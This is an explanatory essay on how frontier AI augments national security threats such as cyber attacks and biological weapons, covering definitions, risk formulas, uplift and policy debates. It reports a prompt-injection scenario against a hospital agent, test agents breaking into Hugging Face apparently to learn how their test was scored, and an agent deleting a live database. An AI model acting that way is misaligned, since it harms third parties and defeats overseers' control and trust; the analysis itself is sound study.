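# Augmented national security risks from frontier AI

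## Frontier AI and national security: the background

Augmented national security risks are threats that states already guard against, such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and that become more likely or more severe when attackers can use the most capable AI systems. Intelligence services were breaking into foreign computers decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968. Almost anyone can now open an account with a private company and use software that can write and debug code, digest technical literature and carry out long tasks on its own. Governments have to work out how much this software adds to what an attacker could do without it.

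### Models and agents

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines a frontier model as one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It warns that the frontier moves quickly, and that it is hard to draw because a model can excel at one task and fail at another that a person would find no harder. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, code and images, then adapt them to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that encode everything the model can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

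An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal, whereas a plain chatbot stops after its answer. Software around the model passes its output to a tool such as a web browser or a command line, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. This loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software among the uses of its GPT-6 Astra model. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* includes a more striking example from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, in which one engineer gave the Claude Fable 5.2 model an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system, and over eight days the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents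 and produced a system that boots on a laptop. This is a company's showcase and probably not a typical result, but it gives a sense of how much work one person can try to hand over.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a reasonable gauge of how fast general capability has grown. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI) into one scale, so that models released years apart can be compared even after the newer ones have maxed out the older tests. In a plot of Epoch's data by Globaia, the best score rises from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so the total rise since GPT-4 is about two and a half times the difference between those two models. Epoch AI estimates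 that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024 and has averaged 14 points a year since September 2024. The November score may be above that trend, since Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the earlier leader's score as 166, but part of the gap could come from Epoch refitting old scores whenever it adds models. A high score also doesn't guarantee dependable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard for an employee.

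### Access and safeguards

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's service, either in an app or by having their own software send requests to the developer's computers. The weights stay under the developer's control, so the developer can monitor use, block requests and close accounts. All eight models in the release table of TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) work this way, including the new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and one from Alibaba in China.

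Other developers publish their models' weights. Baidu, another Chinese company, did so with one of its models at around the same time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. Researchers and small firms like open weights because of this independence, and attackers might like them for the same reason.

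Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse some questions and limit who may use the most capable versions. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of harmful activity, such as weapons work, and block what they catch. Anthropic's November release shows how much depends on safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and the blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Any paying subscriber can use Fable, but most organizations that want Mythos must first pass a verification program.

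OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reported that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Knowing about such flaws helps both the people who repair Firefox and anyone who wants to break into the computers that run it, which is what "dual-use" usually means in this field.

Safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than the version before it, which implies that the earlier model blocked quite a few. Safeguards also offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave out the classifiers and retrain it not to refuse. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, described a related problem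 with distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and if the developer then publishes it, any attacker can use it unimpeded. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies have a commercial interest in limiting the copying of their models, which is a reason to discount his emphasis somewhat, but the evidence for the mechanism he describes does not depend on his testimony.

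### What governments mean by national security

Governments use the phrase "national security" broadly and seldom define it precisely. In his 2009 order on classified information, President Barack Obama defined it as the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. British governments have deliberately kept a definition out of statute so that ministers can apply the term to new dangers. In practice, officials in both countries use it for war, espionage, terrorism, weapons that could cause mass deaths, and attacks on essential services. Threats to national security differ from ordinary crime mostly in their scale and in who is behind them. A gang that shuts down hospitals across a region, for example, is likely to get the attention of ministers and intelligence agencies as well as the police.

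The terms CBRN and critical infrastructure recur constantly in discussions of what worries security officials. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons infect them or expose them to toxins from living things. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons produce one. Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as power, water, hospitals, communications and payments. The US Congress defined it in 2001 as systems and assets so vital that their loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health.

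Security officials divide attackers into state and non-state actors. A state actor is a government, its armed forces or intelligence services, or a group that works under their direction. Non-state actors are criminal groups, terrorist groups, companies and individuals who act without a government's direction. The distinction is often hard to apply. The Federation of American Scientists points out that governments have long worked through contractors, volunteer networks and loosely affiliated hackers in cyber operations, partly so that they can deny involvement, and that commercially available AI tools make such arrangements easier.

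In both cases the attacker is human, and the AI system is a tool. Not everyone agrees with this focus. Some people regard current AI as overhyped and expect these worries to look exaggerated, while others expect AI systems to escape human control and become threats in their own right. A third group takes a middle view, that AI is a powerful but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and that its dangers come mainly from the people and institutions using it. Augmented risks fit most naturally into this middle view but do not depend on it, since someone who fears uncontrolled AI can also fear that AI will make terrorists more capable.

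The private origin of the technology is a complication for governments. Nuclear weapons began inside a government program, and officials could control the materials and the secrets from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, contrasts that history with AI, where private companies hold much of the knowledge and one technology runs through many fields at once. Five public bodies come up repeatedly in attempts to catch up:

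- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend themselves.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body.
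- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organizations in the UK on cyber defense and helps them handle serious incidents.
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests AI models for the British government.

Work on frontier AI and work on national security overlap more each year. UK AISI was among the outside evaluators that tested Anthropic's November models before release. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that the NSA, CISA and a White House office issued a joint statement in early December 2026 about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

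### Risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security planners often break a risk into three factors. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, applied this scheme to AI in its 2026 report with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded the work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. The report also treats threat as the product of intent and capability, so a group that wants to kill but lacks the means poses little threat, as does a skilled laboratory with no wish to hurt anyone. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in software, institutions or people that let an attack succeed. Consequence is the resulting harm, including any that spreads beyond the original target.

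An example with invented figures shows why planners multiply the factors of risk. Suppose a hospital network faces a 20% chance each year that a criminal group will attempt a ransomware attack, in which malicious software locks the network's files until it pays. If an attempt has a 25% chance of success and a success costs $40 million, the expected loss is 0.20 × 0.25 × $40 million, or $2 million a year. If AI raises each factor by half, to 30%, 37.5% and $60 million, the expected loss more than triples, to $6.75 million a year.

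AI could raise the threat to a hospital even if no one becomes more malicious. Meserole testified that relatively unskilled criminals have already made and sold ransomware with the help of AI. He added that small operators in healthcare, water and energy may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time in the past, but that this is likely to change as more of the work is automated. Analysts use the term "uplift" for how much a model helps a given attacker compared with the best tools available without it.

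Vulnerability changes partly because an attacker with a good model can find flaws that nobody had noticed. An intruder is now more likely to find a long-standing flaw in the hospital's old scheduling software. The hospital can also add weaknesses by adopting AI itself. If it installs an agent that can read patient records, open incoming email and send messages outside, an attacker could hide instructions in an email and get the agent to send the records out. Meserole calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", and suggests that for riskier uses no single agent should have all three.

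The main worry about consequences is speed. A hospital intrusion that would be a nuisance if confined to the billing office may lead to deaths if it reaches the laboratory, pharmacy and ambulance desk before staff can disconnect anything. Malware can spread like this without AI. In 2017, NotPetya moved automatically from network to network and caused disruption far beyond its original target. An AI agent that adapts to each new machine might spread this way with less preparation by the attacker, and it would leave defenders less time to react.

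The factors can also decrease. The hospital's technicians can use the same kind of model to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, and offline backups reduce the harm no matter what tools the attackers have. The Federation of American Scientists cites polio as a precedent, since vaccination greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus.

The formula is a heuristic, as the report acknowledges, citing a 2008 critique by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox among others. Its weakness is that the three factors are not independent, because attackers react to defenses. For example, two hospitals might face one attack a year between them, with an attempt succeeding 10% of the time at the first and 50% at the second. A planner who works with averages gives each hospital a 50% chance of attack and a 30% chance that the attack succeeds, for a total of 0.3 successful attacks a year.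 But an attacker who can tell which hospital is weaker will choose it every time, so the true figure is 0.5. AI agents that can probe thousands of networks for the weakest target with little effort would make this error worse.

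## What counts as an augmented national security risk

A national security risk is augmented if the threat predates frontier AI, a person or group intends to do harm, and AI makes that harm more likely or more severe. A terrorist group that uses a model to plan a chemical attack it could not have planned alone clearly qualifies. So does an intelligence service that uses AI agents to break into more foreign networks than its staff could manage.

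"Augmented national security risk" is a description, not an official term. Governments and researchers usually write about "misuse", "malicious use" or "national security risks", as Rosen and Covino do in *After Mythos*, a memo on how the US government should respond to frontier AI. The closest match to the definition above may be in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), which describes AI-enabled cyber tools as "pairing existing malicious intent with enhanced capability", for both governments and other attackers.

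### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back at least to October 2023, when the British government published three papers ahead of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, lists a discussion paper on frontier AI, a forecast that drew on intelligence assessments, and a Government Office for Science study of longer-term risks.

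The central judgment of the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* was that generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images and other content, was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" by 2025, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. This forecast covered about eighteen months, which have now passed. The paper also expected that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which on its scale of probability words means a chance of at least 95%.

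The forecast also defined a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", which is close to the condition on intent in official language, but it didn't apply this definition consistently. It later warned that anyone could pose a threat through "malicious use, misuse or mishap", and its list of the main risks includes data leaks from poor information security and overreliance on a few opaque suppliers. It also covered scams and child sexual abuse images, which are serious crimes but mostly a matter for the police.

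### The three conditions

Whether a threat existed before AI depends on how one describes it. The discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, expected AI to worsen existing cyber risks, but it also said that AI systems create new attack techniques, such as malware that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim. If every new technique counted as a new threat, hardly anything would qualify as augmented. It makes more sense to describe threats by the outcome a government wants to prevent, such as the theft of secrets or the failure of a power grid. (The example wasn't entirely new in any case. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, did no damage on most of the machines it infected.)

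*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a looser rule, counting cyber threats "introduced or amplified" by frontier AI through intentional misuse. This avoids arguments about what is new, but it groups together threats that are not equally easy to assess. Analysts can use records of past attacks and agencies' existing plans to judge how much AI has changed an old threat, but they have much less to compare a new threat against.

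The condition on intent is more controversial. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts for *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, an Alan Turing Institute study, and found that generative AI could amplify digital, physical and political security risks. They also thought a focus on people who set out to do harm was too narrow. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*, they worried about careless experiments, too much trust in what models produce, and organizations that take excessive risks for fear of missing out. Rickli and Vllasi (2025) make a broader criticism in *Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*. They argue that analysts traditionally identified threats by the capabilities and intentions of likely attackers, usually states, and so often overlooked non-state actors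 and the weaknesses that new technologies bring.

Both criticisms seem right about national security as a whole. A ministry that carelessly gives a chatbot access to its files can damage the country without any help from an enemy. But this is a weak reason to put the ministry in the same category as a terrorist cell, because different measures work on each. For deliberate misuse, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists customer identity checks, disruption of malicious users and better protection of models. The remedies listed for unintentional harm are accountability rules and analysis of what caused the failure. Identity checks would not help with the ministry, because its staff are legitimate users.

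The remaining condition is that AI must provide some uplift. A group that uses a chatbot to translate its leaflets gets no uplift if a free translation website would have worked equally well. Similarly, finding a chatbot's answers on a suspect's laptop does not by itself show uplift. The UK government acknowledged in its discussion paper that it was unclear whether frontier models gave would-be weapon makers more help than a web search, because studies had not yet controlled for this.

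### Neighboring problems

Accidents don't meet the condition on intent, because nobody means to cause the harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause code changes. Chin points out that a model can be dangerous because it fails at something people want or because it succeeds at something they don't want. The deletion is an example of the first, and a model that helps an attacker is an example of the second.

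Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A UK government paper describes two ways this could happen. People could gradually hand over decisions until they can't easily take them back, or AI systems could act to increase their own influence. In both cases the danger comes from the AI system, whereas an augmented risk comes from a person using AI as a tool. The two can overlap. The paper notes that a malicious person could deliberately give a system a goal such as self-preservation, which would begin as misuse but might end with nobody, including that person, able to control the system.

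Slow social harms, such as job losses, have no attacker. The World Internet Conference cites Bank of Korea research showing that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, but even if AI caused the whole decline, a counterterrorism unit would have no one to investigate.

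The theft of AI models is harder to classify, because it involves an attacker but espionage long predates AI. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that the models companies keep for internal use are tempting targets for foreign adversaries, with the cost of training one approaching $1 billion. Because AI is what gets stolen, the theft itself is an augmented risk only if the thieves also used AI to get in, though what they do with the model later may well be one. The same test applies to attacks on AI systems. Someone can hide instructions in an email to fool a hospital's AI agent without using any AI of their own.

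A state's own military use of AI is also a separate subject. Armed forces that adopt AI have to consider whether it is reliable and who is responsible for its mistakes, which has little to do with keeping a model away from terrorists. Security professionals still often discuss military use alongside the other subjects. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 practitioners about military uses, cybersecurity, intelligence and CBRN together, and asked about opportunities as well as risks. Governments see opportunities too. The US Department of Defense published a strategy in January 2026 for an "AI-first" fighting force, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that China's armed forces have been looking to build language models into their command and intelligence systems.

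### Three classifications compared

The 2023 discussion paper sorts the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in reviewing the scientific evidence for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The report divides risks by cause. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the categories as malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside their intended limits; and systemic risks, which are broader harms from widespread use.

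The World Internet Conference report came out in November 2026. A researcher at Renmin University in Beijing and another at Cambridge led the project, and most of the writing group work at Chinese institutions, but it does not represent the Chinese government's position. It divides risks by what they damage, which gives five areas. The same problem can end up in quite different places:

| Problem | UK government discussion paper | Bengio and colleagues | World Internet Conference |
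|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyber attack | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse and criminal risks |
| Help with biological weapons | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse and criminal risks, or catastrophic and existential risks |
| Deliberate political deception | Misuse | Malicious use | Information integrity risks |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Malfunctions | Catastrophic and existential risks |
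| Disruption of jobs | Societal harms | Systemic risks | Social cognition and structural risks |

The World Internet Conference's fifth area, critical system risks, covers infrastructure and public services that fail because of the AI they use, whether through error or attack.

"Malicious use" is the closest category to augmented risks, but it is broader. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists ordinary criminal activity under it, along with influence and manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical risks. The British paper relies unusually heavily on intent. It classes deliberate disinformation as misuse, but false information spread through a chatbot's mistake as a societal harm. The World Internet Conference classes both as information integrity risks because both damage public trust.

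Classifying risks by the damage they cause suits people who deal with the aftermath, since a hospital without power needs the same help whether a bug or a hostile government caused the outage. Classifying them by cause is more useful for preventing attacks. The term "systemic" can mislead because sources use it differently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin summarizes it, lists cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation as its four "systemic" risks. Bengio and colleagues use the same word for lost jobs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) separates malicious use from risks that are "global and systemic". That distinction seems hard to maintain, since a malicious attack could cause the failures of energy supply and finance that the paper gives as examples of global risk.

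### Hard cases

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Criminals did it long before AI, they mean harm, and models help them write more persuasive messages, so AI-written phishing meets all three conditions. But most phishing is ordinary crime, so a national security risk must also involve large harm or an important target. The World Internet Conference describes a campaign that probably qualifies, in which attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and tried to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or funds. The FBI has recorded such messages since April 2025.

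Some criminal hacking may qualify too. In June 2026 Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. They planned to use it against many victims, but Google and the maker got the flaw fixed first. Any threshold at which fraud or hacking becomes a threat to the state would be somewhat arbitrary, but one rough guide is whether police and companies can contain the damage case by case. They usually can with a phishing email, but might not have been able to with the zero-day Google described.

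A government with a secret biological weapons program could train its own model and use it to speed up the work. All three conditions would hold for the countries it might attack, though its own officials would presumably call the program defense. So an augmented risk is always a risk to a particular state, and a capability that serves one country can threaten another.

This case also exposes a weakness in the definition. A rival army that fights better because of AI is also an old, hostile threat that AI has made worse, so by the definition's conditions alone it should count. Leaving out ordinary military uses is partly a choice of convenience, which the British forecast and the World Internet Conference report also make. The choice has some justification, since armies' use of AI raises questions of command and escalation that belong to defense policy and arms control. A secret biological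 program is different because a treaty has banned such weapons since 1975, whoever makes them. Leaving it out just because a government owns the model would be a mistake. If anything, it is worse than misuse of a commercial model, because no company controls the weapon makers' access to the model and the safeguards described earlier don't apply.

AI-run political persuasion is harder to classify because people disagree about whether it is harmful. Wagman's *Weaponized AI* treats the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions as a threat to national security. A foreign intelligence service that runs thousands of fake voters online seems a clear case. But a domestic party that openly uses a chatbot to win over voters is campaigning, even if its opponents hate the message. A less clear case is the deepfake video that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which the candidate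 Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the race. The platform removed it after reports, and Connolly won. We can't say whether the video was a national security risk without knowing whether a foreign agency, a local activist or a teenager made it. It seems best to count persuasion only when it is covert or deceptive and there is reason to suspect a foreign state or a group of comparable reach, because a broader definition would have security agencies judging political speech.

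The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the hardest case, since there was no human attacker. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyber attacks when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack, and concluded that the main aim was apparently to understand how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

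Break-ins are an old threat, and AI clearly made this one more likely, but it doesn't meet the condition on intent. Even if the agents themselves intended the break-in, their aim seems to have been to get information about a test, not to harm anyone. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask of any proposal whether the relevant actor is humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, the actor has to be the AI systems, which puts the incident under loss of control. The World Internet Conference likewise cites it under catastrophic and existential risks, because a model got around controls and affected real infrastructure. That is a heavy label for an event that did limited damage, but it fits the kind of failure involved. The same passage cites break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests, which look more like accidents because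 faulty test setups gave the models access to outside systems.

The break-in is still evidence about what AI could add to an attack, though it wasn't itself an augmented attack. If agents can break into a technology company without being told to, a hostile government or criminal group could presumably order similar agents to do the same.

The incident also shows how little the victim may know at the start. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). During those four days, a network defender could not have distinguished the break-in from an attack by a foreign state. Defenders often have to act before anyone knows whether there was any intent, so the definition is more useful for planning and policy than for emergency response.

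### The argument over securitization

Some people doubt that governments should treat AI as a security problem. They fear that doing so encourages secrecy and rivalry and draws attention away from other harms. In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars in Copenhagen developed the concept of securitization to describe how leaders can present an issue as a threat to survival and, if their audience accepts this, take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

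The worry about secrecy is understandable because outsiders can't check a judgment that rests on classified evidence. The United States already keeps secret how strong a model's cyber abilities must be before special procedures apply to it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers treat AI leadership as a national security issue, they create an almost irresistible argument against regulation and turn policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". Companies have adopted the same language. When the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, Amazon replied that technological dynamism and open markets best served the country's economic and national security interests, though a large technology company would probably want those conditions anyway.

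That is decent evidence that the framing can be abused. But the argument is mainly about the claim that a country must win a race, not the claim that criminals or hostile states may misuse a model. Worries about misuse can lead to more oversight, not less. Anthropic judged the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release, and Rosen and Covino wrote that this had strengthened the case for government action. Still, a politician can switch from one claim to the other within a single speech, and the critics are right to watch for that.

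The worry about neglected harms is harder to answer. The British discussion paper of 2023 has sections on job losses and on biased decisions in hiring, lending and healthcare, but neither counts as an augmented national security risk. A government that worked only on this category would ignore them. One response is to define security more broadly. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a workshop held with Canada's Privy Council Office, includes the economy, food and the environment in its definition. It lists malicious use alongside economic decline, great-power war, global tyranny and the loss of control over AI. A broad definition draws attention to more harms, but it also gives security officials control over more of public life, which is what the critics fear. A narrow definition is probably safer, provided that nobody mistakes it for a list of the harms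 that matter most.

Defenders of the security framing reply that somebody has to deal with attackers, and that only security agencies have the necessary intelligence and powers. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* notes that Australia has separate regulators for AI in medical devices and in aviation, but nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI. It argues that the national security community should handle unlikely events with catastrophic consequences. Between 78% and 93% of the experts it cites rated the government's current measures against these AI risks as inadequate. The Strategist is the commentary site of a defense think tank, so it could be expected to favor a security remedy, but the gap it describes looks real.

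The word "only" is too strong. Google discovered the criminals' zero-day campaign, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Companies can see how people use their models, and the UK government expected in 2023 that governments would lack full insight into what private developers were doing. But companies can't intercept a foreign laboratory's communications or arrest anyone. An AI company might notice that an anonymous customer keeps asking about pathogens, and an intelligence service might know that the customer works for a weapons program. Neither could do much with what it knows alone. The case for involving security agencies is strongest for threats like this one, and it isn't a particular reason to have them run the rest of AI policy.

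## How much AI adds to an attack, and for whom

Uplift is the help an attacker gets from a model beyond what the best tools available without it provide. It can be measured as an increase in the chance of success or in the harm done. Uplift depends on the attacker as much as on the model. A chatbot that explains basic programming might double a beginner's chance of writing working malware but add nothing to a professional's.

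Marginal risk is the same comparison made for society as a whole. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research nonprofit GovAI, defines it as the difference in risk from a baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. If a type of attack would cost a country $100 million a year without a model and $110 million with it, the marginal risk is $10 million a year and the absolute risk is $110 million.

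Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory definitions. The research organization RAND counts any improvement in people's performance from access to AI, UK AISI looks at how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for improvements between one version of a model and the next. Developers also make commitments based on uplift without quantifying it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one company whose danger threshold is "material uplift" beyond public research and tools, because the company doesn't define how much uplift is material.

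### The baseline decides the answer

Suppose, with invented figures, that a beginner has a 2% chance of completing some harmful technical task with no tools, 10% with internet search, 18% with an open-weight model released last year, and 20% with a new model. With the new model, the beginner is ten times as likely to succeed as with no tools, twice as likely as with search, and only one-ninth more likely than with last year's model.

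All of these figures are correct, but they have different uses. The comparison with no tools has little practical use, since nearly everyone has a search engine. The comparison with search measures what AI as a whole has added. The comparison with last year's model measures how much a developer could prevent by withholding the new one, which in this case is very little.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that studies of CBRN and cyber risks have usually compared models with internet search. It accepts that other models may be a better baseline for judging a single release, but warns that comparing each open-weight release only with the previous one is a "slippery slope". For example, if every release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6, even though no one ever approves a large increase.

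*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI. GovAI points to policies that go further and let a company weaken its protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. This has some logic, because blocking a request achieves little if the attacker can take it elsewhere. But if every company follows this rule, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. It would be better for developers to publish comparisons with both existing AI and the world before AI, because a small increase in risk over last year's model can hide a large total increase.

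A baseline without AI is getting harder to measure. Researchers can randomly assign some people to work with a model and others without it, but people in the second group may secretly use another model, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. The results also apply only to the model and kind of user tested, and may be out of date by the time they are published.

The argument over baselines has been sharpest for open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) found too little research to say how much risk these models added beyond that of existing technology. Under their framework, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps, analysts specify the threat, examine the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and then estimate how much risk a release adds. *Frontier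 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

A model could help a terrorist by saving time, even if, as skeptics say, it learned from published text and can explain only what is already public. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a forum post, argues that it is better to ask how hard an attack would be for someone than whether they are capable of it. This seems right, because people give up. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used past plots, surveys and other data to estimate that, of people willing to spend at least a month on a biological attack, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year, with wide uncertainty. So if a model cut a year's project to three months, about four times as many people would see it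 through.

Safeguards also affect how much AI adds to an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that developers estimate how long an attack takes without the model, how long it takes with the model once the user has got around its safeguards, and how much time novices are willing to spend. A safeguard that a patient user can eventually defeat may still be useful if most users would give up first.

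### Four terms of expected harm

For any type of attack, the harm a country should expect in a year is:

Expected harm = actors with intent × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used these four terms to model nine kinds of cyber attack. The formula is a more detailed version of threat × vulnerability × consequence. It separates the number of attackers from how often they attack, and it makes an attack's chance of success depend on both the attacker's skill and the target's weaknesses.

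AI can change every term. It can tempt people to try attacks they previously lacked the skill for, and automate the work so that each attacker tries more often. It can make each attempt more likely to succeed. It can also increase the damage, for example by letting a gang take on a bigger company or demand a better-judged ransom. As with the hospital network's ransomware risk, modest increases in each term multiply into a large overall increase, which an analyst watching only one term might miss. Defenders can use AI to bring the odds of success and the damage back down.

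In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage compared with a world where attackers had no useful AI. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs, but the increases did not vary consistently with attackers' skill, and no single term explained most of the increase across the models. Estimated risk fell in the other two models, which covered espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The fall was partly due to an expectation that clumsy tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly an artifact of how the estimates treated uncertainty.

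These numbers deserve little weight. Most came from language models playing the part of experts. Nine human experts also gave estimates for ransomware against small companies, and they expected a much larger increase in risk than the models did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI has improved a lot since they made these estimates.

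The baselines are probably better than the uplift estimates, at least for cyber attacks, which are common enough to leave records. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report asking a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. He objected to all three. The same test would probably not work as well for biological attacks, which are very rare. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that unreliable biological data and the role of unwritten laboratory know-how make it hard to set credible baselines.

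### Why small errors become large ones

The chance of success is the most complicated of the four terms, because a serious attack has many steps and usually all of them have to work. Murray and colleagues list the steps each attack needs, estimate the chance that each step succeeds, and multiply the chances together.

The starting figures in this illustration are invented. An attack needs five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, and success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. The whole attack then succeeds 0.24% of the time, or about once in 400 attempts. The table shows how that changes if AI multiplies the chance of every step by the same amount. The multipliers are the central estimate and the two ends of the uncertainty range from a laboratory trial of AI help for novices.

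| AI multiplies each step by | Chance of each step | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 30% | 0.24% |
| 0.74 | 22% | 0.05% |
| 1.4 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 2.62 | 79% | 30% |

AI's effect on a single step could be anywhere from a modest hindrance to a substantial help, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds ranges from about 1 in 2,000 to nearly 1 in 3. Two careful analysts could therefore accept the same trial and reach very different conclusions about the danger.

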